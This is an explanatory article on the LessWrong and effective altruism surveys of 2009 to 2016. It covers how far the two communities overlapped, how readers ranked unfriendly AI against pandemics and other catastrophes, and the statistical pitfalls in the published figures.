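# What LessWrong and effective altruism surveys recorded about community overlap and AI risk, 2009–2016

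## The two communities and the surveys they ran

Between 2009 and 2016, volunteers ran eight online surveys of two communities with many members in common. Six surveys went to readers of LessWrong, a website about reasoning, and two went to people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible. The surveys covered a wide range of topics, including politics, religion, IQ and, in one year, the ratio of finger lengths. The most important questions were whether LessWrong readers were also effective altruists, which catastrophe they thought most likely to kill most of humanity, which causes effective altruists supported, and where both groups donated. The answers are the main numerical record of how far the communities overlapped in those years and how their members ranked risk from artificial intelligence against their other concerns.

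### LessWrong, effective altruism and two nonprofits

LessWrong is a group blog and forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, started it in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson had been writing. Its core texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky on probability, bias and clear thinking, though many readers arrived through his Harry Potter fan fiction instead. The rationalist community grew up around the site, with local meetups and related blogs.

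The surveys mostly measured readership of the site, a looser category than membership of its community. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who ran most of them, reported in *2014 Survey Results* (2015) that of 1,503 respondents, 528 read the site without an account, 989 had never been to a meetup, and 427 had read all or almost all of the Sequences. LessWrong respondents therefore included both people who had organised their social lives around the site and people who visited it occasionally.

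Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can, mainly through their donations and careers. Its early organisations included GiveWell, which evaluates charities; Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate a tenth of their income; and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. People in the movement usually sorted its work into four areas: global poverty, animal welfare, the far future, and "metacharity", which is work to build up the movement and other effective charities. Work on the far future included existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers from a disaster. In the surveys, an effective altruist is anyone who answered "yes" to a question about EA.

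Two nonprofits close to LessWrong appear repeatedly in the survey questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, works on risk from advanced AI. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, so older survey questions use "SI" or "SIAI" instead of "MIRI". The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning techniques. Alexander's donation questions put MIRI and CFAR on a single line, so gifts for AI research can't be separated from gifts for rationality workshops in his totals. "Unfriendly AI", an option in the question about catastrophes, is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare.

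### Six surveys of LessWrong readers

Alexander, who wrote on the site as Yvain, ran the first five surveys mostly alone, though Ozy helped process the answers in 2013 and 2014. LessWrong's *Surveys* page, an index of survey posts, lists two notices from him, dated 26 April and 3 May 2009, and his results, dated 12 May. That first survey drew 166 people.

He ran the survey again in November 2011 and then every autumn through 2014, advertising it with a post on LessWrong. From 2012 on, he also published a post before each survey where readers could criticise the draft and propose questions. The 2012 call for critiques drew 481 comments, and the post with the 2014 questionnaire drew 728. Readers therefore had some influence on the questionnaires, which helps explain their length and in-jokes.

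Turnout rose to 1,090 in 2011. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander noted that 165 respondents had no karma (points users earn when others vote for their posts) and 406 had skipped the karma question, so he could show only that the other 519 posted on the site. The next three surveys drew 1,195, 1,636 and 1,503 respondents.

Other volunteers took over the survey in 2016. A user named Elo asked for suggestions in February and posted the questionnaire on 30 March. Another user, namespace, handled the analysis, publishing the first results on 14 May and more until September. They named it the Diaspora Survey because they wanted to reach people who had moved from LessWrong to related blogs and forums, as well as those still reading the site. It had 3,083 respondents, about twice as many as in 2014.

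Alexander released the raw answers each time, after removing people who wanted privacy (twelve in 2009, 160 in 2011 and 73 in 2014). In 2012 he also removed everyone who had skipped the privacy question, nine duplicate entries and one garbled entry, leaving 1,067 people in the public file. In 2013, 1,480 people agreed to publication. The 2016 team also published a dataset. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, ran regressions on two years of the data in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, to see whether age and income explained why the typical self-described effective altruist on LessWrong gave so little. Counts from Alexander's public files should be slightly lower than those in his write-ups, which include people the files leave out.

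### Two surveys of effective altruists

Effective altruists had no comparable survey until 2014. The *Timeline of effective altruism*, a chronology of the movement, dates the announcement of the first one to 2 May of that year, and a notice went up on LessWrong three days later. The organisers were .impact, a network of volunteers on EA projects, and Charity Science, a nonprofit that raised money for effective charities. In the announcement, *2014 survey of effective altruists*, Tom Ash, who collected the data, said he planned to ask around 40 questions, mostly multiple choice, and to give $250 of his own money to one participant. He promised to share the anonymised results publicly. The survey was also meant to supply information for practical projects, including a map of effective altruists with contact details and a register of planned donations, which respondents could opt into.

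The team shared the link through EA groups on Facebook, LessWrong, Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, Animal Charity Evaluators and several mailing lists, including those of MIRI and of CFAR alumni. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main umbrella organisation, did not share it.

Ash collected the answers and a separate group analysed them, to keep him from steering the collection towards results he had already seen. He saw a draft on 5 October 2014, and the analysts excluded all responses received after that. They put their data and scripts on GitHub. Peter Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford, led the analysis and posted the results on 17 March 2015. Wildeford (2015), introducing *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, attributed the delay to "seven months of hard work and planning fallacy".

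*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, states in its summary that 2,408 people took the survey. It later explains that this figure counts unique visitors to the page, and that opening and closing the page was enough to create a blank entry. Only 1,146 visitors answered whether they could, "however loosely", be described as an EA. Of those, 813 said yes, and the analysis of causes, donations and demographics covers only them.

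For the second survey, Moss and Ash, writing for the team, asked the community for question ideas and described the survey as a community project run through .impact. The organisers opened it in November 2015 to the EA Facebook group only, with instructions not to share it further, and advertised it more widely from 1 December. This time the prize was a $250 donation to the winner's favourite charity. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy, 2016) reports 2,904 respondents, 2,352 of whom called themselves effective altruists. The team judged that these 2,904 had answered sincerely, and the comparable figure from the year before is 1,146. The number of respondents and the number of EAs were each between two and a half and three times the previous survey's.

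### Dates, sizes and topics

The table lists each survey under the year it opened. "Donations" means a question about amounts given, and "causes" means a question about which causes the respondent supported or prioritized.

| Survey | When open | Respondents | EA identity | Type of catastrophe | Causes | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2009 | Spring; results 12 May | 166 | No | No (overall chance only) | No | No |
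| LessWrong 2011 | 33 days from 1 November | 1,090 | No | Yes | No | No |
| LessWrong 2012 | 23 days from 3 November | 1,195 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| LessWrong 2013 | 40 days from 22 November | 1,636 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EA Survey 2014 | May; analysis stops at 5 October | 2,408 page loads; 1,146 usable; 813 EAs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for 2013 |
| LessWrong 2014 | 27 days from 26 October | 1,503 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
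| EA Survey 2015 | From November | 2,904; 2,352 EAs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for 2014 |
| LessWrong 2016 (Diaspora Survey) | From 30 March; results 14 May | 3,083 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No row has a "yes" in all four topic columns. LessWrong readers picked the catastrophe they thought most likely, while effective altruists said which causes they supported, with AI risk among the options. Neither group answered both questions. The two answers are not equivalent, because somebody can think a pandemic is the most likely disaster and still give to AI research, or the reverse.

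The surveys also added questions gradually. In 2009 Alexander asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people, but his write-up doesn't say what kind of catastrophe respondents had in mind. The survey asked about that in 2011. Questions about donations followed in 2012, with separate lines for charity as a whole, for the Singularity Institute and CFAR together, and for research on ageing. In the 2013 results, a line for other existential-risk charities replaces the one for ageing. The question about EA identity first appears in 2013, so there is no survey figure for dual membership in LessWrong's first four years. In 2014 Alexander added a second EA question, on whether respondents took part in the community, and asked readers to rate MIRI's mission and its effectiveness from 1 to 5.

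There was no LessWrong survey in 2010 or 2015. Alexander called the 2011 survey the second, and the list of past turnouts in *2023 Survey Results*, by a later organiser, Screwtape (2024), has no entry for either year. The site did carry smaller items in those years, such as a poll on Asperger's syndrome in May 2010 and a link to a survey of modafinil users in September 2015. Some confusion comes from lists that date each survey by when its results were published. Alexander published the 2013 results in January 2014 and the 2014 results in January 2015, so such a list seems to include a 2015 survey and lack a 2013 one.

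There was no EA Survey in 2016. For the next one, in 2017, the organisers emailed people who had taken the 2014 or 2015 editions. Both of those editions asked about donations in the previous calendar year, so the 2015 survey's donation data are for 2014. One reader of the 2015 announcement asked whether the repeated "2014" in the questionnaire was a mistake, but it was deliberate.

### Who is in the percentages

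All eight surveys were opt-in online questionnaires, since nobody had a list of all LessWrong readers or all effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. The closest thing to a random sample was a side check on the 2014 EA Survey, for which Hurford and colleagues invited 200 randomly chosen members of the EA Facebook group; 28 took part. The results therefore describe the people who answered, who may not be representative of either community.

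The surveys' percentages are not always directly comparable. Most respondents skipped some questions, and the organisers sometimes reported shares of respondents (everyone in the survey) and sometimes shares of answerers (those who answered that question). In *Survey Results*, his 2009 write-up, Alexander reported that 45% of readers were libertarians, which was 62 of the 138 people who had given a readable answer about politics. In 2014 he reported 25.2%, which was 379 of all 1,503 respondents. Comparing these two figures makes the fall look steeper than it was. Libertarians went from 37% to 25% of respondents, or from 45% to 26% of answerers.

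The EA Survey of 2014 has the same problem within a single report. Hurford and colleagues give the share of men as 61% in a table and 75% in a sentence just below it. Both figures are correct, because 498 men are 61% of the 813 EAs in the sample and 75% of the 664 who answered the question about gender. Ash had guessed in his announcement that more than 70% of effective altruists would be male, which is right only by the second figure. The 2016 LessWrong team avoided the problem by publishing its results both ways. Men were 66% of its respondents when blank answers were counted and about 85% when they were left out.

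Averages always cover only the people who answered the question, even in write-ups whose percentages include those who skipped it. Alexander's mean donation for 2014, about $1,997, is based on the 1,009 people who gave a figure and excludes the other 494 rather than counting them as zeros.

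## How many people belonged to both communities

None of the eight surveys counted the people who belonged to both communities. To do that, the organisers would have had to ask the same respondents whether they were rationalists and whether they were effective altruists. A questionnaire for readers of Alexander's own blog, the undated *SSC Survey*, does have both questions. One is about identifying as a "Less Wronger" or "aspiring rationalist", and another, a few lines later, is about identifying as an effective altruist. The surveys of 2009–2016 measured looser connections, and all of the following could pass for "overlap":

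- Identifying as an effective altruist. The LessWrong surveys of 2013, 2014 and 2016 had a yes-or-no question on this. So did both EA Surveys.
- Taking part in the EA community. The LessWrong surveys of 2014 and 2016 had a separate question on this.
- First hearing of effective altruism through LessWrong. This comes from the EA Surveys, where respondents picked one source.
- Being drawn further into effective altruism by LessWrong. This also comes from the EA Surveys. In 2014 respondents could name as many influences as they liked.

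The LessWrong surveys can show what share of LessWrong readers were effective altruists, and the EA Surveys can show what share of effective altruists found effective altruism through LessWrong. It's easy to mistake one share for the other.

### LessWrong readers who called themselves effective altruists

Alexander's first survey, in 2009, came before people used the name "effective altruism". The questionnaire behind *Survey Results* asked about the best level of aid to the Third World, and this question gives the earliest, though weak, sign in the surveys of readers' attitudes to giving. Somebody might have favoured more aid because they cared more about distant strangers or because they thought aid worked well, and somebody who cared a great deal might have favoured less because they thought government aid was wasted.

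From 2013 on there are direct answers:

| Question | Yes | No | Yes, as share of respondents | Yes, as share of answerers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist, 2013 | 468 | 883 | 28.6% | 34.6% |
| Effective altruist, 2014 | 422 | 758 | 28.1% | 35.8% |
| Effective altruist, 2016 | 665 | 1,030 | 21.6% | 39.2% |
| Takes part in EA community, 2014 | 191 | 987 | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Takes part in EA community, 2016 | 314 | 1,390 | 10.2% | 18.4% |

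Just over a third of the people who answered called themselves effective altruists. In *2014 Survey Results*, Alexander wrote that the numbers had barely changed since the year before, despite what he considered impressive outreach by the EA community.

The figures are easy to misread because some people skipped the question. In 2013, 54% of respondents said no and about 17% gave no answer. One LessWrong reader treated both groups as having said no, and wondered what the other 71.4% could possibly believe if they didn't think altruism should be effective.

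The 2016 analysis contains a more consequential version of the same mistake. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four* reports an 11.13% increase in EA membership since 2014, with a warning that the 2014 percentages didn't add up to 100. The figure comes from subtracting 28.1% of all respondents in 2014 from 39.2% of the people who answered the question in 2016. Membership rose by about 3.5 percentage points among people who answered the question, and fell by 6.5 points among all respondents. The reported 5.7-point rise in community participation has the same flaw, and was 2.2 points among those who answered.

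For 2016, the share of people who answered the EA identity question is probably a better figure than the share of all respondents. Around 45% of respondents left that question blank, but most of them had probably already given up on the very long questionnaire. About 1,690 people answered the question on political interest, and almost exactly as many answered the one on EA identity.

The organisers of the 2016 survey sought out people who had left LessWrong, so the overall percentage doesn't describe only LessWrong readers. They also broke down the answers by community, and listed only 354 people under LessWrong itself. Of these, 136 (38%) were effective altruists. The share was 41% among the 837 people from Slate Star Codex, 50% among the 216 who belonged to LessWrong meetups and 59% among the 151 in rationalist Facebook groups. Some people may be counted in more than one community. But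 the higher figures for meetups and Facebook groups suggest that people with social ties to the rationalist community were more likely to be effective altruists than people who just read the website. If so, the site-wide percentages understate the share of effective altruists among rationalists in the narrower sense of people with those ties.

These shares describe survey respondents, not all users of each site. Hacker News, a general forum for programmers, has a share of 36%, nearly the same as LessWrong's, but that is the share of effective altruists among 253 Hacker News users who also filled in a survey for the LessWrong diaspora.

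### Why 2013 has two totals

In their report on the 2014 EA Survey, Hurford and colleagues give two counts of effective altruists in the 2013 LessWrong survey, 468 early in the report and 432 (35% of those who answered) in the appendix. They don't explain the difference, but it very likely comes from the privacy question.

The larger total, 468, covers all 1,636 respondents. Only 1,480 let Alexander publish their answers, and Hurford and colleagues needed individual answers for their appendix, which compared the ages, diets and incomes of effective altruists in the two surveys. If the 156 people who withheld their data were as likely as everyone else to be effective altruists, about 45 effective altruists should be missing from the public file. The actual difference is 36, which is close enough. The 35% fits too, since a file of 1,480 people should contain about 1,220 who answered the question.

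*LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* used a copy of the 2013 data with 1,547 rows, so more than one version of the file may have circulated. The right total for the whole survey is still 468, and 432 is useful only alongside other figures from the public data.

### Identifying and taking part

Far fewer LessWrong readers took part in the EA community than identified with it. In 2014, 422 called themselves effective altruists and 191 said they took part in the community. Even if all 191 participants were among the 422, they would make up only 45% of that group, so at least 231 people identified as effective altruists without saying that they took part. In 2016, the same was true of at least 351 of the 665 who identified as effective altruists.

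In the 2014 LessWrong survey, more than a third of the people who answered the identity question belonged to both communities by that measure, and about a sixth did by the participation question. The difference matters for any claim about the two communities as social groups. Someone who has read a few essays, agrees with them and donates to a recommended charity once a year can reasonably answer yes to the identity question without ever having met another effective altruist or posted in an EA group.

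Participation also seems to have been less common among newer survey-takers. To avoid counting people twice, Branwen dropped everyone from the 2014 data who reported taking an earlier LessWrong survey. Of those who remained and answered the participation question, 45 out of 495 (9%) took part in the EA community, compared with 16% of everyone who answered. This may be because people drifted from LessWrong into effective altruism over time, or because those who stay and fill in surveys every year are more inclined to join things, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

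### Effective altruists who came through LessWrong

The 2014 EA Survey asked whether people identified, "however loosely", as effective altruists. Among those who had heard of the term and answered both questions, 795 said yes and 171 said no, so 82% counted as effective altruists. Another 11 people said yes despite never having heard of effective altruism, which puzzled the analysts. The 82% figure was higher than LessWrong's 36% because the question set a lower bar than LessWrong's and because people who don't care about effective altruism had little reason to take a survey about it.

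The survey asked the 813 effective altruists where they had first heard of the movement. LessWrong was the most common answer, with 255 people, or 31.4% (34.2% if the 68 people who didn't answer are left out). Another 119 named friends, 82 Giving What We Can, 41 80,000 Hours, 39 GiveWell and 37 a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. The report prints the share for Giving What We Can as 11.32%, but 82 out of 813 is 10.1%. The printed figure is the share for the 92 people who answered "other" and was evidently copied into the wrong cell.

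LessWrong was also the group most often credited with getting people more involved, though by a smaller margin, with 316 mentions to GiveWell's 267, personal contact's 237 and Giving What We Can's 180. Hurford and colleagues point out that the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because people could choose several groups here but only one first source. Still, at least 61 of the 316 must have first heard of effective altruism elsewhere, since only 255 people first heard of it on LessWrong. The number who credited LessWrong with introducing them to the movement, getting them more involved, or both lies between 316, if everyone who discovered the movement there also credited it with their later involvement, and 571, if none of them did, which is 39% to 70% of the sample. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom, since people who discovered effective altruism on LessWrong were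 presumably more likely than others to credit it with their later involvement.

All these figures may be too high for the movement as a whole because of where the organisers advertised the survey. But 80,000 Hours also found LessWrong to be an important source when it surveyed its own users, so advertising alone doesn't explain LessWrong's prominence.

People who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong were not necessarily persuaded there. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories*, an essay on how people came to the movement, notes LessWrong's lead in the survey (with a count of 257 instead of 255) but warns that it's hard to tell how many of these readers already agreed with the arguments when they encountered them. The author's impression is that people who find LessWrong already tend to share a certain outlook. This seems right to me, but a person can have that outlook for years without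 acting on it until they hear that a movement exists.

 

Comments in the 80,000 Hours survey suggest that people who discovered effective altruism through LessWrong or Singer's talk often became fully involved only after following a link to 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can or GiveWell (80,000 Hours, 2014).

In the 2015 EA Survey, .impact found that 20% of 2,352 effective altruists had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. It was still the most common first source, ahead of personal connections and written works such as books and articles, at 11% each. Another 20% of respondents gave no answer, so LessWrong's share of those who answered was about 25%. GiveWell had overtaken LessWrong as the group that got the most people more involved, and LessWrong's share of recruits fell further in later surveys.

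### From percentages to numbers of people

In 2014, 422 LessWrong respondents called themselves effective altruists, or 35.8% of the LessWrong readers who answered. Hurford and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists in the world. If the 422 were the entire overlap between the communities, they would be 42% of a movement of 1,000 people, or 21% of a movement of 2,000.

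In general:

people in both = share of LessWrong readers who are EAs × number of LessWrong readers

people in both = share of EAs who read LessWrong × number of EAs

The two shares are equal only if the communities are the same size or have no members in common. Converting either share into a number of people requires knowing the size of the community it is a share of.

Nobody could say how many people belonged to LessWrong. Alexander wrote in *2012 Survey Results* that his respondents were probably only a small sample of the people who could fairly be called Less Wrongers. If LessWrong had 5,000 readers and 35.8% of them were effective altruists, the overlap would be about 1,790 people, close to the top of Todd's range for the entire movement. With 10,000 readers, it would be about 3,580, far more effective altruists than Todd thought existed. So either LessWrong was small, or readers who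 didn't take the survey were much less likely to be effective altruists, or Todd was using a stricter definition of effective altruist.

Estimating the overlap from the EA side doesn't work much better. At the low end of Todd's range, 1,000 effective altruists, the share who read LessWrong must have been higher than the 31.4% who first heard of effective altruism there. That percentage would give an overlap of 314 people, but 422 had already identified themselves as effective altruists on the LessWrong survey.

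Todd's estimate is hard to assess. Hurford and colleagues say that he based it on the 80,000 Hours survey, but the 80,000 Hours write-up contains no estimate of the movement's size. It reports on 206 users, 165 of whom considered themselves "active" supporters of effective altruism, a higher bar than being an EA "however loosely". If Todd was counting active supporters, his total isn't directly comparable with the 813 people in the 2014 EA Survey. The choice of definition can change an estimate a lot. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* estimated that there were about 2,315 highly engaged effective altruists and 6,500 active ones (90% interval for active: 4,700 to 10,000).

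Branwen combined the public data from 2013 and 2014, removed repeat respondents, and was left with 564 self-described effective altruists. A few may be counted twice because some people didn't say whether they had taken an earlier survey, and others are missing because they kept their answers private. A reasonable minimum is therefore about 550 different people who took a LessWrong survey in those two years and said they were effective altruists. If Todd and these respondents meant the same thing by "effective altruist", that would be roughly a quarter to a half of the movement, based on his range for its size.

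### People the questions classify badly

One respondent to the 2013 survey said they agreed with the philosophy of effective altruism but had been undecided about whether to identify as an effective altruist. They remembered that they hadn't donated in the past year and concluded that they shouldn't claim the label. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2017 Series Qualitative Comments Summary* also describes several people who supported the movement's principles but didn't consider themselves part of it, in some cases because they gave nothing to effective charities, often for lack of money.

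Of the 1,701 people who gave an opinion of effective altruism in the 2016 LessWrong survey, 1,344 (79%) were positive or mostly positive. Only 665 people identified as effective altruists, so at least 679 liked the movement without saying they belonged to it. They don't count as dual members under a definition based on self-identification, which seems correct. But the 79% is a better measure of how far EA ideas had spread on LessWrong than the 39% who identified as effective altruists.

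Other people in the same financial position answered yes. Alexander, in a comment that Branwen quotes, said that five years earlier he would have been very excited about effective altruism and written a lot about it, but would have reported $0 in donations. Two students with the same beliefs and the same amount of money could therefore be counted differently, depending on whether they thought an effective altruist had to be donating already.

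The 255 people in the 2014 EA Survey who first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong can include some who no longer read the site. Those former readers probably wouldn't have seen a LessWrong survey, so they would be missing from the 422. Whether they still belong to the rationalist community depends on what they did after leaving. In 2012 Alexander knew of one friend who had missed the survey because she spent her time in the LessWrong chat channel, and of another who mostly just went to meetups. Both were plainly members of the community, and a count of the site's readers could easily omit them. Someone who lost interest in rationality and now runs a malaria charity is not a member, but the question about first sources puts all three in the same category if they discovered effective altruism on LessWrong.

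Someone who learned of effective altruism from a friend and started reading LessWrong daily a year later belongs to both communities but isn't among the 255. Hurford and colleagues don't report how many of their 813 effective altruists were reading LessWrong at the time, so we don't know how many had left the site or arrived late, and 255 could be higher or lower than the number of current readers in the sample.

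## Which catastrophe LessWrong readers thought most likely

From 2011 on, the LessWrong surveys asked readers which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100". The options were a bioengineered pandemic, a natural pandemic, unfriendly AI, nuclear war, environmental collapse, economic or political collapse, an asteroid strike, and nanotechnology ("grey goo", or tiny machines that copy themselves out of control). Respondents could also write in their own answer.

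In every survey that asked the question, more respondents chose a bioengineered pandemic than any other catastrophe. Unfriendly AI came second or third, which surprised some readers because Yudkowsky, who founded the site, had spent years arguing that AI could kill everyone.

### One choice out of eight

The question's wording seems to have stayed the same throughout. A reader quoted it in a discussion of the 2011 results, and Alexander printed it with his 2012 results. In *2013 Census/Survey* (2013), which asked for changes to the next questionnaire, Alexander linked a draft that was "so far exactly the same as last year's". Elo wrote in *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), which opened that year's survey, that it was based on Alexander's 2014 survey.

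An answer to this question shows which of the eight disasters a respondent thought most likely, but not how likely they thought it was. Suppose one reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and everything else lower, while another puts AI at 10% and a bioengineered pandemic at 12%. Only the first reader would choose AI, even though the second reader's estimate for AI is ten times as high.

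The votes don't measure how bad people thought each disaster would be. The survey didn't ask what people feared, although Alexander called a bioengineered pandemic "the most feared" of the existential risks in *2011 Survey Results*. One reader pointed out in the comments that somebody could consistently think unfriendly AI half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times worse. That person should vote for nuclear war, because the question was about likelihood.

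"Existential risk" is an imprecise name for these disasters. A reader of the 2012 results noted that the survey's definition differed from that of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the term. Under the survey's definition, a disaster that kills 95% of people counts even if the survivors rebuild and go on to colonise the galaxy. Bostrom would call a disaster existential if it killed 5% of people but permanently prevented humans from settling space, which the survey's definition excludes.

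The choice of death threshold can change whether AI or a pandemic ranks as more likely, judging by a survey that Bostrom ran with Anders Sandberg, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In July 2008 they asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chance of each type of disaster before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of 10% for an engineered pandemic that killed at least a billion people and 5% for a superintelligent AI that did so. For human extinction, the pandemic estimate fell to 2%, while the AI estimate stayed at 5%. The participants apparently thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas a pandemic would usually leave survivors. LessWrong's threshold of 90% lies between a billion deaths and extinction, so a reader who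 shared the participants' views could have voted for either. People who attend a conference on disasters may well overestimate their likelihood, but this survey did produce a separate estimate for each disaster.

The 2100 deadline also kept some people from voting for AI. The LessWrong surveys included a question about when the "singularity" would occur, meaning roughly the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. The questionnaire still had no definition of the term in 2016, and the organisers recommended adding one. The median answer was 2080 in 2011 and 2090 in 2014, and in both years a quarter of answers were 2150 or later. Between a quarter and a half of the people who gave a date therefore expected the singularity after 2100. They had little reason to name AI as the most likely catastrophe before 2100, even if they thought it was the greatest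 danger humanity would ever face. One reader who had answered 2350 made this point in 2011.

The question also leaves out how many people already work on a problem and whether more work would help, so a respondent could name pandemics and still reasonably donate only to MIRI.

### The votes from 2011 to 2016

Percentages for 2011 to 2014 are shares of survey respondents, and those for 2016 are shares of people who answered the question. The last row uses the same base every year, which excludes write-in answers and people who skipped the question.

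| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (bioengineered) | 194 (17.8%) | 272 (23%) | 374 (22.8%) | 310 (20.6%) | 355 (22.5%) |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 (16.5%) | 160 (13.5%) | 233 (14.2%) | 244 (16.2%) | 271 (17.2%) |
| Nuclear war | 151 (13.9%) | 155 (13.1%) | 210 (12.8%) | 239 (15.8%) | 326 (20.6%) |
| Environmental collapse | 145 (13.3%) | 171 (14.5%) | 251 (15.3%) | 218 (14.5%) | 252 (16.0%) |
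| Economic or political collapse | 134 (12.3%) | 137 (11.6%) | 175 (10.7%) | 151 (10.0%) | 136 (8.6%) |
| Pandemic (natural) | 89 (8.2%) | 99 (8.4%) | 145 (8.8%) | 113 (7.5%) | 120 (7.6%) |
| Nanotechnology | 46 (4.2%) | 49 (4.1%) | 57 (3.5%) | 47 (3.1%) | 18 (1.1%) |
| Asteroid strike | 46 (4.2%) | 43 (3.6%) | 65 (3.9%) | 64 (4.3%) | 64 (4.1%) |
| Unfriendly AI, among people who picked one of the eight | 18.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

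Alexander's 2011 write-up gives environmental collapse 12.3%, the same as economic collapse, but 145 out of 1,090 is 13.3%.

The 2016 analysis reports that AI's share rose by one percentage point from 2014, but this repeats the mistake in its EA figures. Calculated on the same base, AI's share was 17.6% in both years.

Unfriendly AI ranked second in 2011 and 2014. It ranked third in 2012 and 2013, behind environmental collapse, and third in 2016, behind nuclear war. Small shifts in votes could change these rankings. In 2014, AI received only five more votes than nuclear war.

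The survey split pandemics into two options, bioengineered and natural, so their lead over AI depends heavily on whether you combine them. In 2011, bioengineered pandemics got 194 votes and AI got 180. Adding natural pandemics raises the pandemic total to 283. In 2012 and 2013, the two pandemic options together got more than twice as many votes as AI.

Adding the votes for engineered and natural pandemics together probably still understates the support for pandemics. Someone who puts 5% on an engineered pandemic, 4% on a natural one and 6% on AI would vote for AI, even though they think a pandemic of some kind is likelier. They would have chosen a single pandemic option if the survey had offered one, and nobody with consistent estimates would have switched the other way. The votes can also be grouped differently. In 2014, bioengineered pandemics, unfriendly AI and nanotechnology together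 received 601 votes, or 40% of respondents, so one could also say that LessWrong readers mostly expected a catastrophe to come from new technology.

Some respondents may not have taken the wording very literally. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, and if impacts that large happen about that often, the chance of one before 2100 is around one in a million. The 64 people who chose asteroids in 2014 must have either thought everything else on the list was even less likely or picked a disaster that sounded big enough. Some of those who chose economic or political collapse may have done the same, since a collapse would have to be extraordinarily severe to kill nine people in ten.

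### The chance of reaching 2100

Respondents answered an older question about the chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe of this size. The mean answer was 67.6% in 2011, 71.1% in 2012 and 72.1% in 2014, and the median was 80% in all three years. The means were lower because a minority were much more pessimistic. In 2011, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 50% or less. Alexander wrote that most of the 2011 probability estimates were within one or two points of those from 2009, which he took as a sign that they reflected prevailing opinion in the community and not just the views of whoever happened to answer.

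Multiplying the chance of catastrophe by AI's share of the votes doesn't give the probability that readers assigned to an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that the eight disasters cover all the possibilities, must give the one they name at least an eighth of that, or 2.5%. If they name AI, their estimate for it could be anywhere from just over 2.5% to 20%. If they name something else, their estimate for AI could still be just under 10%. So even among people who agree on the overall risk, someone who didn't vote for AI could think an AI catastrophe almost four times as likely as someone who did.

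### What readers thought of MIRI

The 2014 ratings of MIRI come closer to measuring whether readers thought AI risk was worth working on. *SSC Survey*, a closely related questionnaire from that year, gives the two statements in full. The first says that MIRI's mission, mathematical research relevant to friendly self-improving AI, "is very important". The second says that MIRI is "a well-run organization that pursues its goals effectively", whatever the respondent thinks of those goals.

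On average, 1,412 people rated the importance of MIRI's mission 3.90 out of 5, and 1,336 people rated its effectiveness 3.23. The median rating for the mission was 4, so at least 706 people agreed that it was very important. Only 244 people named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. Even if all 244 were among the 706, at least 462 people agreed with the mission but didn't name AI. At least a quarter of the people who rated the mission, about 353, gave it a 5, so even if all 244 were in this group, more than 100 people gave the mission the highest rating but didn't name AI.

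These ratings also have problems. A respondent could rate both MIRI's mission and malaria nets as very important, because the question didn't require a choice between causes. People also tend to agree with survey statements. On the other hand, the statement was specifically about mathematical research, so someone who was very afraid of AI but thought MIRI's approach was hopeless might have disagreed.

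Respondents rated MIRI's effectiveness lower than its mission, with a median of 3, the middle of the scale. That may reflect unfamiliarity rather than a belief that MIRI was badly run, since most readers had never been to a meetup, let alone seen the inside of the organisation. People who rated the mission highly tended to rate its effectiveness highly too (a correlation of 0.395), but plenty of respondents must have liked the goal more than the organisation pursuing it.

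Respondents who agreed more strongly with MIRI's mission also tended to give higher probabilities to other ideas Yudkowsky had argued for: the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the revival of people frozen after death, and someone now alive reaching the age of 1,000. In *2014 Survey Results*, Alexander named this cluster the "Agrees with the Sequences Factor". The correlations with MIRI's mission were between 0.22 and 0.29, far too weak to suggest that readers accepted or rejected all these ideas together.

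### A column read backwards

Alexander found that belief in global catastrophic risk was negatively correlated with most of the cluster, including agreement with MIRI's mission (−0.174), and he called this weird. MIRI exists to prevent a catastrophe, so its supporters should be more worried about catastrophes than other people are.

Alexander probably mistook the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for the chance of one. The 2014 results list "P Global Catastrophic Risk" with a mean of 72.14 and quartiles of 55, 80 and 90. In 2012, "No catastrophic risk" had the same quartiles and a mean of 71.1. If the 2014 column really did record the chance of a catastrophe, the average estimate had risen from 29% to 72% in two years, and the quartiles matched the 2012 figures for avoiding one by coincidence. It is much more plausible that Alexander kept the old question and shortened its label. He had started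 the 2013 questionnaire from the 2012 one, and he described the 2014 draft as much the same as the year before's.

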